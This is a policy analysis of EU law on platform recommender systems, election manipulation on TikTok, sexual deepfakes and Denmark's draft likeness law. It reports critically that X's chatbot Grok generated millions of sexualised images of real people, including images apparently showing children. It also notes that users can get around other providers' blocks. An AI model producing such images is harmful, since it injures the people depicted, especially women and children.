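Researchers without access to a platform's data usually study its feed with sock puppets, which are test accounts that imitate users. They give the accounts different political interests and record what the platform recommends to each.

The largest such audit of TikTok in an election covers the United States. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Kaufman, Rahwan and Zaki, 2025) describes 323 experiments with accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia. Each account first watched either Republican or Democratic videos, and the researchers then collected its recommendations. The accounts viewed about 394,000 videos between 30 April and 11 November 2024. Those trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their side than those trained on Democratic videos.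 The Democratic accounts saw about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side than the Republican accounts did.

X showed an imbalance in the same direction. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites an audit that used 120 sock puppet accounts during the same election and found that right-leaning accounts gained the most from recommendations to people who did not follow them.

These numbers show what the platforms recommended but not why. Someone may have adjusted the ranking in favour of one party, or one party's videos may have held viewers' attention longer, and outsiders cannot fully measure how long videos hold attention. An 11.8% difference in recommendations also does not mean that anybody changed their vote. The test accounts were much simpler than those of real users, who follow friends, search for things and watch videos unrelated to politics.

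*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) used 25 accounts created for imaginary users aged 22 to 25. TikTok starts playing a video as soon as it loads, so looking at the feed would have trained it further. To avoid this, the researchers read the ID numbers of the first ten recommended videos and then closed the session. They excluded accounts whose feeds did not reflect the intended political leaning even after retraining, which made the comparison clearer but the accounts less typical of ordinary users.

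Audit results also go out of date quickly because platforms keep changing their systems. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time. An audit must also be running before something goes wrong. A test account created today can't show what a 20-year-old in Bucharest saw in November 2024, so only TikTok's own records could provide that information.

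### What the DSA requires of recommender systems

Several DSA duties bear on the first demand. One is in Article 27, which requires every platform except the smallest to explain the main parameters of its recommender systems in plain language in its terms and conditions. The platform must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have to change those parameters. It can comply by writing that likes, viewing time and location influence the feed. It need not publish exact weights or explain why a particular video appeared. A Romanian voter could have learned from such a page that engagement affects the feed, but not that some of the engagement was fake.

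Article 38 also requires very large platforms to offer at least one option for each recommender system that is not based on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's data to predict their interests. TikTok users who choose this option see videos that are popular in their region and around the world. This protects privacy and prevents the feed from adapting to a person's weaknesses. But it does little against coordinated accounts, because they make videos seem more popular than they are.

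The central duties are in Articles 34 and 35. Very large platforms must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Under Article 34, these risks include negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes. Platforms must examine how their recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and data practices contribute to the risks, and whether others could manipulate the service through fake accounts or automation.

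Article 35 then requires platforms to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. For example, a platform may test and change its algorithm, remove fake accounts faster or employ more moderators who know the local language. The Commission's election guidelines suggest further measures.

The quality of these assessments varies. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's 2025 report on wellbeing risks. The report rates a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks" as a whole, at medium-high before countermeasures and medium after them. TikTok's main countermeasure is to avoid showing too many similar videos in a row, but the report does not specify how many. TikTok cites removals of videos that broke its rules as evidence that the risk has fallen. Isola objects that the countermeasure concerns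 videos that do not break the rules, so the number of removals cannot show whether it works.

Article 37 requires a platform to pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it has met its duties. DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections* reports that the auditing firm KPMG said it lacked the information to form an opinion on TikTok's risk assessment for 2024, the year of the annulled election. KPMG explained that the Commission's proceedings against TikTok were still open and that it did not know the criteria on which they rested. The Commission's investigation thus hindered the audit, although both were meant to enforce the same rules.

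Article 40 lets the Commission and the authority in the platform's home state demand the data they need to monitor compliance, and order the platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. Researchers can also obtain internal data, but through a slower process.

1. A researcher applies to the national authority, describing the project, the systemic risk it concerns, the data it needs and why other sources are not enough.
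2. The authority in the platform's home state, which is Ireland for TikTok, checks the application and turns it into a formal request.
3. The platform grants access or asks for changes, for example because it does not have the data or because disclosure would endanger trade secrets.
4. If the two sides disagree, they can use mediation before the authority settles the terms of access.

Goanta and colleagues argue that a basic problem with this procedure is that researchers must specify the data they want, when only the platform knows what it has. To study the Romanian campaign, researchers would need to know which videos TikTok recommended, how engagement developed over time and which accounts TikTok suspected of being fake. The detailed rules for this kind of access took effect only in October 2025, almost a year after the vote.

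The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and impose periodic penalties until it complies. It can also order interim measures in urgent cases when users are at risk of serious damage. Neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes its global revenue, so the maximum fine for TikTok is not public.

### The cases against TikTok and X

The Commission responded to the Romanian election within days, ordering TikTok on 5 December 2024 to preserve data on election risks for all national elections in the EU between 24 November 2024 and 31 March 2025, according to European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts*. It opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December.

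The European Commission is examining whether TikTok managed the risk that coordinated or automated accounts would manipulate its recommender system, as well as TikTok's policy on political advertising and paid political content, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*. It is also examining whether TikTok took enough account of the regional and linguistic features of national elections. The material it began with included the declassified notes, TikTok's risk assessments from 2023 and 2024, and internal company documents, according to The Diplomat Bucharest (2024).

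Almost two years after opening its investigation into TikTok, the Commission has not reached a decision and does not appear to have issued preliminary findings. On 8 October 2026 its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that it was still requesting a large amount of information and evidence from TikTok, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). He added that other European elections could provide further evidence. The law sets no deadline for such an investigation (Fortune, 2024).

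The Commission can point to steps TikTok has taken to detect and label political accounts better, and Regnier called the company "extremely cooperative" in February 2026, according to Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026). But two Romanian members of the European Parliament, Vlad Voiculescu and Dan Barna, described the slow reaction as "a danger to democracy", Romania Insider reported.

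The Commission has made more progress in other cases.

| Platform and subject | Start of proceedings | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok: manipulation of elections and political advertising | December 2024 | Commission still collecting evidence in October 2026 |
| TikTok: addictive design, minors and "rabbit holes" | February 2024 | Preliminary findings in February, July and November 2026 |
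| TikTok: researchers' access to public data | February 2024 | Preliminary findings in October 2025 |
| TikTok: advertising transparency | February 2024 | Closed in December 2025 after binding commitments |
| X: checkmarks, advertising archive and data for researchers | December 2023 | €120 million fine in December 2025, challenged in court |

The findings of 6 November 2026 are the most relevant to the eight states' first demand, although they concern mental health rather than elections. The Commission believes that TikTok's feed draws people into "rabbit holes", long series of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image. Officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). They want TikTok to rely more on what users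 say they want to see and less on signals such as viewing time.

The investigators spent two and a half years developing their methods. With help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, they analysed about 20,000 videos, choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. They also obtained internal documents and data, but one official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". TikTok can still contest the findings. Gizmodo reported that the company called the February findings on addictive design "categorically false and entirely meritless".

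This method would be harder to apply to an election. Psychiatrists can give an opinion on whether hundreds of videos about weight loss harm a vulnerable teenager, but no expert can similarly judge how many legal videos about one candidate are too many. A limit on repetition could also restrict a popular candidate who had manipulated nothing. Fake engagement is a better target, because a regulator can act against it without judging the political message.

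On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the DSA. It found that X's blue checkmark deceived users, because anyone could buy it without a meaningful check of their identity. It also found that X's archive of advertisements lacked required information and that the company obstructed researchers' access to public data. The first finding is relevant to impersonation and the other two to transparency, but none was about how X ranks posts.

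X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X, and the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine. The case is separate from the Commission's inquiry into Grok, the AI chatbot on X. It is uncertain how much of the Commission's interpretation of these transparency duties the court will accept.

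### Whether the gap lies in the law, enforcement or data

The DSA already covers most of the first demand, so a new general duty to be transparent about algorithms would add little.

Slow enforcement is a bigger problem. Georgescu's accounts gained most of their reach in a few weeks, whereas platforms assess risks once a year and the Commission has spent almost two years on the election case. Some of this delay is understandable, because the Commission has to prove a failure in TikTok's risk management, not just the existence of fake accounts, and a weak decision could fail in court. But the rabbit-hole case also took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. Unless the Commission uses its power to order interim measures, the DSA is unlikely to stop manipulation during a campaign.

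National authorities can be a weak point as well. According to EU DisinfoLab, Spain's DSA coordinator still lacked the powers to press platforms to act when the country voted on 29 November 2026. One in five of nearly 1,200 TikTok videos about the election spread claims of electoral fraud. Governments that want stricter supervision from Brussels can start by giving their own regulators the powers the DSA already provides for.

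The law has some narrower gaps. It sets no deadline for the Commission to finish a case and no measurable standard for an "effective" measure against manipulation. KPMG's failed audit shows why the missing standard matters, since an auditor cannot check a platform against undefined criteria. Guidelines could fill part of that gap without a new law. Ranking by engagement is also legal in principle. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, presented in September 2026, would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children, Martin reported. The eight states could ask for a similar rule for political content shown to adults, but platforms would then have to decide which videos are political.

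Lack of access to data is a problem mainly for people outside the Commission. Officials could test TikTok's feed without its exact algorithm because they had internal documents and data. Researchers and voters have neither, and they still cannot tell whether the intelligence services or TikTok described the 25,000 accounts more accurately.

Platforms usually object that more openness would expose trade secrets, because ranking systems are expensive to develop and competitors would benefit from knowing their weights. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the weights, but a weak one against inspection by a regulator that must keep them confidential. Article 40 already lets a platform ask for changes to a researcher's request if it would reveal trade secrets.

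Privacy is a stronger objection. A person's viewing history can reveal political opinions, illnesses and sexual orientation, and removing the name does not always prevent identification. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic collected Facebook data through an app, and the data ended up with a political consultancy that used it to target voters. Researchers can reduce the risk by working with totals or in secure environments from which they cannot copy individual records. These limits make some studies impossible, especially those that follow how one person's feed changes.

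The third objection is that published rules help manipulators. If TikTok disclosed that a share counts ten times as much as a completed view, sellers of fake engagement would sell more shares. The Commission keeps its own test methods secret for a similar reason, so that platforms cannot adapt to them. But secrecy did not protect Romania, where the operators did not need published weights because anyone can learn by trial and error which kinds of activity increase a video's reach.

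These objections apply much less to publishing results. After each election, platforms could report how often they recommended each candidate's videos, how much of the engagement they later judged to be fake, and how quickly they removed it. These figures would not reveal the ranking weights or what any individual had watched. They would still depend on the platform's ability to recognise fake accounts, so an auditor would have to check a sample. In Romania, they would at least have given the court evidence beyond intelligence notes whose methods it could not explain to voters.

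## Sexual deepfakes: Grok and the EU ban

The eight states' second demand is for action against the abuse of AI. The EU took one such step on 2 December 2026, when the AI Act began banning AI systems that make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers added the ban after users of X used the platform's chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The ban took effect about eleven months after the scandal, but the Commission's DSA inquiry into it is still open.

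### What Grok produced

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is available within X. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes how users in late 2025 and early 2026 had it alter photos of real people through simple text requests. Grok produced images of children undressed, in sexualised positions and sometimes being physically harmed. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the targets also included women, celebrities and politicians, and users needed only ordinary photos from the internet. Grok posted many of the images publicly on X.

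The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted over 11 days and scaled up the results. It estimated that about 3 million images were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The New York Times used a more cautious method and estimated that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

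The 23,000 figure is an estimate that could be too high or too low, although Vergnolle treats it as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images. It rests on roughly 100 images in the sample, so the margin of error is about a fifth either way. The campaign group also counted people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so many of the 3 million images may have been legal. It is also impossible to tell from an image alone whether the person in it agreed. Still, even the lower estimate works out at 200,000 images a day, far too many to have come from a few determined users who had found a loophole.

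### How X responded

X first put the responsibility on its users. In early January its Safety account warned that anyone who had Grok make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported that Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and minors on 7 January. X then limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, so fewer people could misuse it, but the function remained. In mid-January it announced technical restrictions for all users.

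These did not fully solve the problem. In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, the chatbot's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents.

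The company seems to have spent little on prevention. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

### The DSA case

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X over Grok on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X met its duty to assess and reduce systemic risks when it built Grok into the platform. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, had already opened its own investigation, Indonesia Tribune reported.

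X's risk reports are likely to be important evidence. X has published three, and Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread as a low risk because it considered its controls sufficient. X's measures to protect minors mostly concerned their age and access to the platform, and did little for a child who had never used X but whose photograph someone else had uploaded.

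The case may depend on whether Grok counts as part of X. Vergnolle distinguishes three variants of the chatbot and argues that it is either part of X's service or a related system, which the risk assessment must also cover. X could reply that Grok is a separate product with its own website and app. That argument is reasonable for the images on Grok.com but weak for a chatbot that answered users in public posts on X.

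The Commission had not decided the case by 3 December 2026. Vergnolle considers it a test for the whole law, because if regulators cannot act over child sexual abuse images, which are clearly illegal, they will find it even harder to act over disinformation. But as in the TikTok election case, the Commission must prove a failure of risk management, not just that the images are illegal.

### What criminal law already covered

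The EU had agreed before the scandal to make some of this conduct a crime. Its 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to punish people who create or alter images so that someone appears to take part in sexually explicit activities, and then publish them without that person's consent. This applies only if publication is likely to cause serious harm. States must also punish threats to publish such images in order to coerce someone. The maximum penalty for these offences must be at least one year in prison, and states have until June 2027 to comply.

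This leaves several gaps. Someone who makes an image and keeps it private does not commit the offence. The directive's provision on manipulated images refers to sexual activities, so it may not cover a fake picture of someone simply standing naked, although member states can go further in their own laws. Above all, the directive punishes the person who publishes the image and has little effect on a company that sells the tools to make it.

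The rules on children are stricter. In June 2026 negotiators agreed on an updated directive that criminalises new technological offences and gives prosecutors more time to bring charges, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

### How the ban entered the AI omnibus

The Commission had presented the AI omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. The proposal contained no ban on sexual deepfakes. The Council and the Parliament each added one to their negotiating positions in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Members of the Parliament had campaigned for a ban, and the Belgian digital minister, Vanessa Matz, was among those in the Council who backed what became known as the "Grok amendment".

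The Council's version of the ban covered child sexual abuse material as well as "nudifier" apps, which turn an ordinary photo of a person into a nude one. The Parliament's version focused on images made without consent and exempted systems with effective safety measures, according to the European Parliament's announcement *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final text combines both and describes in more detail when a provider is liable.

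| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Commission proposes the omnibus without a ban |
| January 2026 | Scandal over Grok's images |
| March 2026 | Council and Parliament add a ban to their positions |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators agree on a common text |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves it |
| 29 June 2026 | Council approves it |
| 24 July 2026 | EU publishes the regulation |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban takes effect |

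### What the ban covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to the list of prohibited AI uses in Article 5 of the AI Act. The first concerns systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of an identifiable person engaged in sexually explicit activities. The person's consent to the making of that material must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The second concerns systems that make child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Where national law allows it, police can still use such material in investigations, and testers can check whether a system produces it.

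A provider, the company or person that puts a system on the market, breaks the ban if the system is intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can achieve without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. A general-purpose system is therefore legal if its safeguards are good enough.

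The regulation's explanatory part lists possible safeguards: removing unsuitable pictures from the training data, training the system to refuse certain requests, filtering its output, detecting abusive accounts and letting people report images. The measures must match the current state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them. When someone reports that a safeguard has failed, the provider must take reasonable steps to correct it.

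The ban also applies to deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use an AI system in a professional capacity. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency whose software produces a nude by accident does not break it. Private individuals who use AI for personal purposes are not deployers.

| Who | AI Act ban | Criminal law on fake sexual images of adults |
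|---|---|---|
| Provider of the AI system | Applies if the system is meant for such images or lacks adequate safeguards | Mostly depends on national law |
| Company, party or authority that uses it | Applies if it uses the system for this purpose | Can apply to the people who publish the image |
| Private user | Does not apply | Applies to publication under the 2024 directive; national law may go further |

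The ban does not cover cartoons, images of people nobody can identify, or realistic pictures of partly dressed people whose intimate parts are not visible. It would therefore usually not cover the many Grok images that put women in bikinis or underwear, however degrading they were. The ban also allows edits that brighten an existing nude photograph or change its background, because they do not expose more of the body.

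### One portrait and three tools

Suppose a man wants a realistic nude image of a colleague and has only her portrait from their employer's website.

He first tries a general image tool run by a large technology company. The company did not design it for nude images, so whether it breaks the ban depends on its safeguards. If the tool refuses the request and checks its output, and the company repairs known weaknesses, it may stay on the market even if an inventive user occasionally succeeds. If ordinary users regularly obtain such images, the company is breaking the ban and must fix or remove the function that makes them, but it need not withdraw the whole tool, according to Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*.

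The line between these two cases is still uncertain. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude images of people, but users can get around the blocks. The regulation gives no percentage, so an authority will have to decide how often this may happen before the safeguards count as inadequate.

The man then finds an app that advertises nude versions of any photo. This is the simplest case, because making such images is the app's purpose. Its provider could stay within the law only by reliably obtaining proof that the woman had agreed. Having the man tick a box to confirm her consent would hardly be enough, since that doesn't prove she gave it. A provider based outside the EU is also liable if it offers the app to people in the EU.

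Finally, he downloads an open model, which its developer has published for anyone to run and modify. The AI Act's bans also apply to open-source systems. If the published version readily makes nude images of real people and has no adequate safeguards, the developer may be liable. If the man has to retrain it first, that is probably a significant technical change, for which the original developer is not responsible. According to Köver, someone who removes the safeguards and publishes the altered version becomes the provider of a new system and is liable for it. But if the man alters the model only for his own use, he has not put anything on the market, so the ban does not apply to him.

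It also does not apply to him in the first two cases, because he is a private user in both. If he sends the image to the whole office, he may be committing a crime under national law. The result would be different if he worked for a political campaign that wanted to humiliate an opponent, because the campaign would be a deployer.

### Fines and the authorities that impose them

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). An app company with a turnover of €2 million would therefore pay at most €140,000, which may not deter a profitable business. Authorities can also cut off a company's access to the market (Euronews, 2026), which could hurt it more than the fine.

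National authorities supervise most providers. In Germany this is the Federal Network Agency, which received more than 40 new posts for its work on the AI Act, Köver reports. But shortly before the ban took effect, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Belgium has chosen a likely authority, but its parliament has not yet passed the necessary law.

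The Commission's AI Office has sole responsibility for systems built into very large platforms, and for most systems whose provider also develops the underlying general-purpose model. Grok on X falls into both categories. The AI Office can demand information, inspect a company's premises and impose fines. But the Commission's DSA investigators and the AI Office can use each other's evidence against a company only if the company agrees, so they may have to collect some of it twice.

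On 3 December, Commissioner Virkkunen promised the European Parliament that the ban would be applied effectively. The Commission can keep that promise itself in the case of Grok, but it depends on the national authorities for small apps. It cannot use the ban to punish X for the images of January 2026, because the ban did not yet apply. The DSA case is still the EU's main instrument for those events.

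### Too broad or too narrow

Digital-rights groups fear the ban will affect legal content. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper with Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others, accepts that the harm is severe but calls the terms for intimacy and sexual content too vague. The groups expect companies to block too much, which would harm sex workers, consenting adults and access to sexual health information. They also argue that a developer should not be liable merely because someone can misuse or break into a general-purpose system.

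The regulation's explanatory part describes the ban as a justified and closely tailored restriction on freedom of expression, limited to realistic images of identifiable people who have not consented. Providers of general-purpose systems need only reasonable safeguards and do not have to rule out every misuse. This addresses the worry about liability well, but it is less convincing on excessive blocking. A company cannot easily check whether the person in a photo has consented, and it faces a large fine if it allows too much but no penalty under the ban if it refuses a legal request. Most large providers will therefore probably refuse all such requests.

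Other critics think the ban misses much of the trade in these images. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material. They linked 50 members to such material. Of these, 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. They found live fake images of only eight of the 50, all women. For 22 members they found "gateway" pages, which combine a politician's biography or portrait with a link to a tool for making the images.

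A gateway site offers no AI system of its own, so the ban may not apply to it. Shultz and colleagues want to extend the rules to these sites and require search engines, payment services and web hosts to act. They also criticise the EU's lack of a fixed deadline for removing the images, which the United States and the United Kingdom require within 48 hours. These proposals would do more than the ban for people whose images are already online, since the ban is meant to prevent new ones. EDRi also points out that companies in the EU can still develop forbidden systems and export them.

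Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new rule when it had not finished enforcing the old one. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, told Euronews there had been "a big lack of legal certainty" before the ban. The DSA already gave the Commission a way to act against X, but its heaviest duties do not apply to a small nudifier app with its own website. The ban therefore changes more for such apps than for Grok.

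### Why the EU acted so fast

The EU agreed on a text about two months after the first official positions in favour of a ban, and put the ban into effect in less than nine, much faster than the DSA. This shows that the EU can legislate on AI abuse within a year, but the circumstances were unusually favourable.

Most importantly, a suitable proposal was already under negotiation, so the Council and the Parliament could add the ban to it without waiting for the Commission to propose a separate law. They also had a deadline, because strict rules for high-risk AI systems would apply from 2 August 2026 unless the omnibus postponed them. Governments and companies that wanted the delay therefore had a reason to finish quickly. Few politicians wanted to defend apps that digitally undress people without their consent.

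A ban on political deepfakes would be harder to agree on. Lawmakers would have to separate deception from satire, and a court might have to decide during a campaign whether a video was misleading.

EDRi complains that the omnibus had no robust impact assessment, and that lawmakers bypassed the AI Act's own procedure, under which the Commission reviews the list of banned practices every year. The groups also object that a popular ban made it easier to pass a law that weakened other safeguards. The ordinary procedure would have allowed more time to consult the people affected and examine problems such as gateway sites, and would have given countries like Belgium longer to appoint an authority before the ban took effect.

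## Impersonation: Denmark's likeness law and the rules on scam adverts

The eight states' third demand is for protection from impersonation. This would cover a fake video of a politician endorsing a policy she opposes, which the ban on sexual deepfakes does not. EU law contains no general right to one's own face and voice, so Denmark is trying to create one in its national law. The EU has addressed the separate problem of fraudsters who use a trusted face or name to get money, mainly through its rules on payments.

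### What Denmark wants to protect

In June 2025 the Danish government and six other parties agreed to protect people against the sharing of realistic digital imitations, according to a paper by the culture ministry, Kulturministeriet. The ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which Denmark sent to the Commission for comment, gave 1 July 2026 as the starting date. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, did not introduce a bill in parliament until 8 October 2026, and she hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026).

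Under Section 73a of the draft, nobody may make a realistic, digitally generated imitation of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. These characteristics include appearance, voice and movements, and imitating one of them can be enough, for example a voice that many people would recognise. The protection lasts until 50 years after the person's death. It covers everyone, famous or not, and expressly includes foreign nationals, so Christodoulides could invoke it in Denmark. A separate provision protects performers against imitations of their performances.

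An imitation counts as realistic if people are likely to confuse it with the real person. In the draft's examples, subtle fangs or elven ears might not be enough to take a video outside the ban, but neon green skin and pink eyes probably would. A digital portrait that looks like a painting is also outside the ban, because nobody would mistake it for a recording.

The ban covers only sharing, so someone who makes an imitation and keeps it private does not break it. Breaking the ban carries no criminal penalty. The imitated person can sue for compensation and ask a court to have the imitation removed. But the drafters' main aim was to make the DSA's procedures for illegal content apply, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service. Once Denmark makes unauthorised imitations illegal, users can report them to platforms, the EU's IP Helpdesk (2026) noted.

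According to Kulturministeriet, this route would require platforms to remove the content only in Denmark, so people elsewhere might still see it. Removal there would help a Danish minister a good deal, since her voters live in Denmark, but it would do little for a Cypriot minister.

### Satire and its limits

The draft exempts imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of those in power. It does not exempt misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as their life, health, reputation or property. The October bill keeps both the exemption and its limit, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

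A video of a prime minister singing about her own tax policy would normally be allowed. A realistic video of a health minister telling diabetics to stop taking insulin probably would not be, even if its maker called it a joke. Many cases will be less clear. The legal think tank Justitia warned that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", so the limit could create uncertainty for satirists. *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del Spørgsmål 29*, a written question from the Danish parliament, raised this concern with the minister and asked whether the government had documented any deepfakes that threatened democracy in Denmark.

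Stampe has since pointed to Karsten Hønge, a politician from the Socialist People's Party whose identity was misused in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. This is evidence of how common the problem has become, but not of any effect on voters. She accepts that it will be hard to decide what counts as satire and wants the courts to do so.

### One fake video and the routes against it

Stampe has been a target too. B.T. reported that someone turned a picture from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. Suppose the video showed her endorsing a policy she opposes, and an anonymous user posted it on a large platform. Danish law already gives her several ways to respond.

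She would probably start by sending the platform a notice. The DSA requires platforms to let anyone report illegal content, decide on each report diligently and give reasons. If the platform refuses to act, she can complain to it and then go to an out-of-court dispute body. But her notice must name a law that the video breaks, and the DSA sets no fixed deadline for the decision.

Defamation is an obvious candidate, and in Denmark it carries up to a year in prison, or up to two years in serious cases. However, the statement must be liable to offend the victim's honour. A video in which Stampe confesses to taking bribes would meet that test, but one in which she changes her mind about taxes probably would not.

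The offence of identity theft fits better. It covers improperly manipulating someone's appearance and sharing the result, and the official comments on the provision mention deepfakes. The maximum penalty is six months in prison. Victims generally have to bring such cases themselves, although prosecutors may sometimes step in at their request. Stampe would therefore have to find out who the anonymous user was, then prove that this person acted intentionally and improperly. The court can order the video deleted when it convicts someone, which could be long after an election.

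Under data protection law, Stampe's face and voice can count as personal data, so anyone who uses them needs her consent or another legal basis, regardless of their intent or any harm to her honour. But these rules do not apply where they would conflict with freedom of expression, and the maker of a political video will probably rely on that freedom.

Existing copyright law gives Stampe a more direct route, because she took the original picture herself and a photographer has the exclusive right to copy and publish a photograph. She could report the video as an infringement of that right, though its maker might rely on the exception for parody. If a press photographer had taken the picture, the right would belong to the photographer and Stampe could not use it.

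She would be in a stronger position if the video advertised a product. Danish marketing law forbids companies to use a person's image without consent, as does an unwritten principle that the Supreme Court applied in a 1965 case about the actor Buster Larsen. Neither helps much against a political message with no commercial purpose.

Section 73a would spare her most of these difficulties. She would have to show only that the imitation was realistic, that it was public and that she had not agreed to it. It would not matter why it was made, whether it harmed her honour or who took the picture. A platform could check the three requirements much more easily than it could judge a defamation claim.

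Even so, the new rule might not cover the video that upset Stampe. She acknowledged that such a video may have the word "satire" at the end or appear on a satire page. The drafters assume that the ban will not cover imitations that are clearly satirical or clearly marked as imitations. Stampe wants judges to settle doubtful cases, but a platform would have to decide first, without a court hearing both sides.

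### Whether copyright is the right instrument

Many critics support Denmark's aim but object to its choice of law. In August 2025 the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz called the Danish plan and a similar Dutch bill the "right idea, wrong legal framework". Copyright traditionally helps people share creative work and earn money from it through licences, whereas Denmark wants to use it to stop people from sharing imitations. Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del Spørgsmål 26* (2025) put this apparent paradox to the minister.

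The Commission made a similar objection in February 2026. According to *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* (Preiss, 2026), it asked Denmark to revise the draft, which it thought might breach EU rules, expand platforms' liability and fit badly with the AI Act. *European Commission echoes concerns about Danish copyright proposal on deepfakes* (COMMUNIA, 2026) describes the comments in more detail. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for wider access to culture and knowledge, had already raised several of the same points.

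The Commission's basic objection is that a person's face or voice is not a creative work. Copyright rewards people for creating works and encourages them to create more, but people have faces and voices without any such incentive. It also doubted that terms such as "making available to the public", which EU law developed for works, would suit a person's appearance.

Its other points are more practical, and one concerns Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. Under that article, large sharing platforms must try to keep out works that rightsholders have identified, which they usually do with filters that compare each upload with a reference file. If the article also covered imitations of performances, platforms would in effect have to filter for them too. A filter can recognise a copy of an existing song, but there is no reference file for a new song in an imitated voice. The filter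 would have to detect resemblance instead, and could easily block a legitimate parody.

The protection of performances would also last too long. Denmark wanted it to continue for 50 years after the performer's death, but EU law ends performers' rights 50 years after the performance.

The last problem affects politicians more directly. The AI Act requires certain users of AI to label deepfakes, and a label may remove the risk of confusion on which the Danish right depends. Someone who puts a small "AI-generated" notice on a humiliating video might therefore defeat the victim's claim. The drafters partly accept this, writing that a clearly marked imitation will not immediately create enough confusion. That is defensible if the law is meant to prevent deception, but much harder to defend if it is meant to give people control over their own faces.

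Denmark's reply is mostly practical. According to the draft, the rule for ordinary people is closely related to the one for performers, and copyright law already governs much of the material people use to make imitations. The new provision would supplement, not replace, the unwritten rules on personality rights, which protect a person's dignity and identity. *Deepfakes*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, adds that placing the protection in the Copyright Act "does not turn it into an actual copyright".

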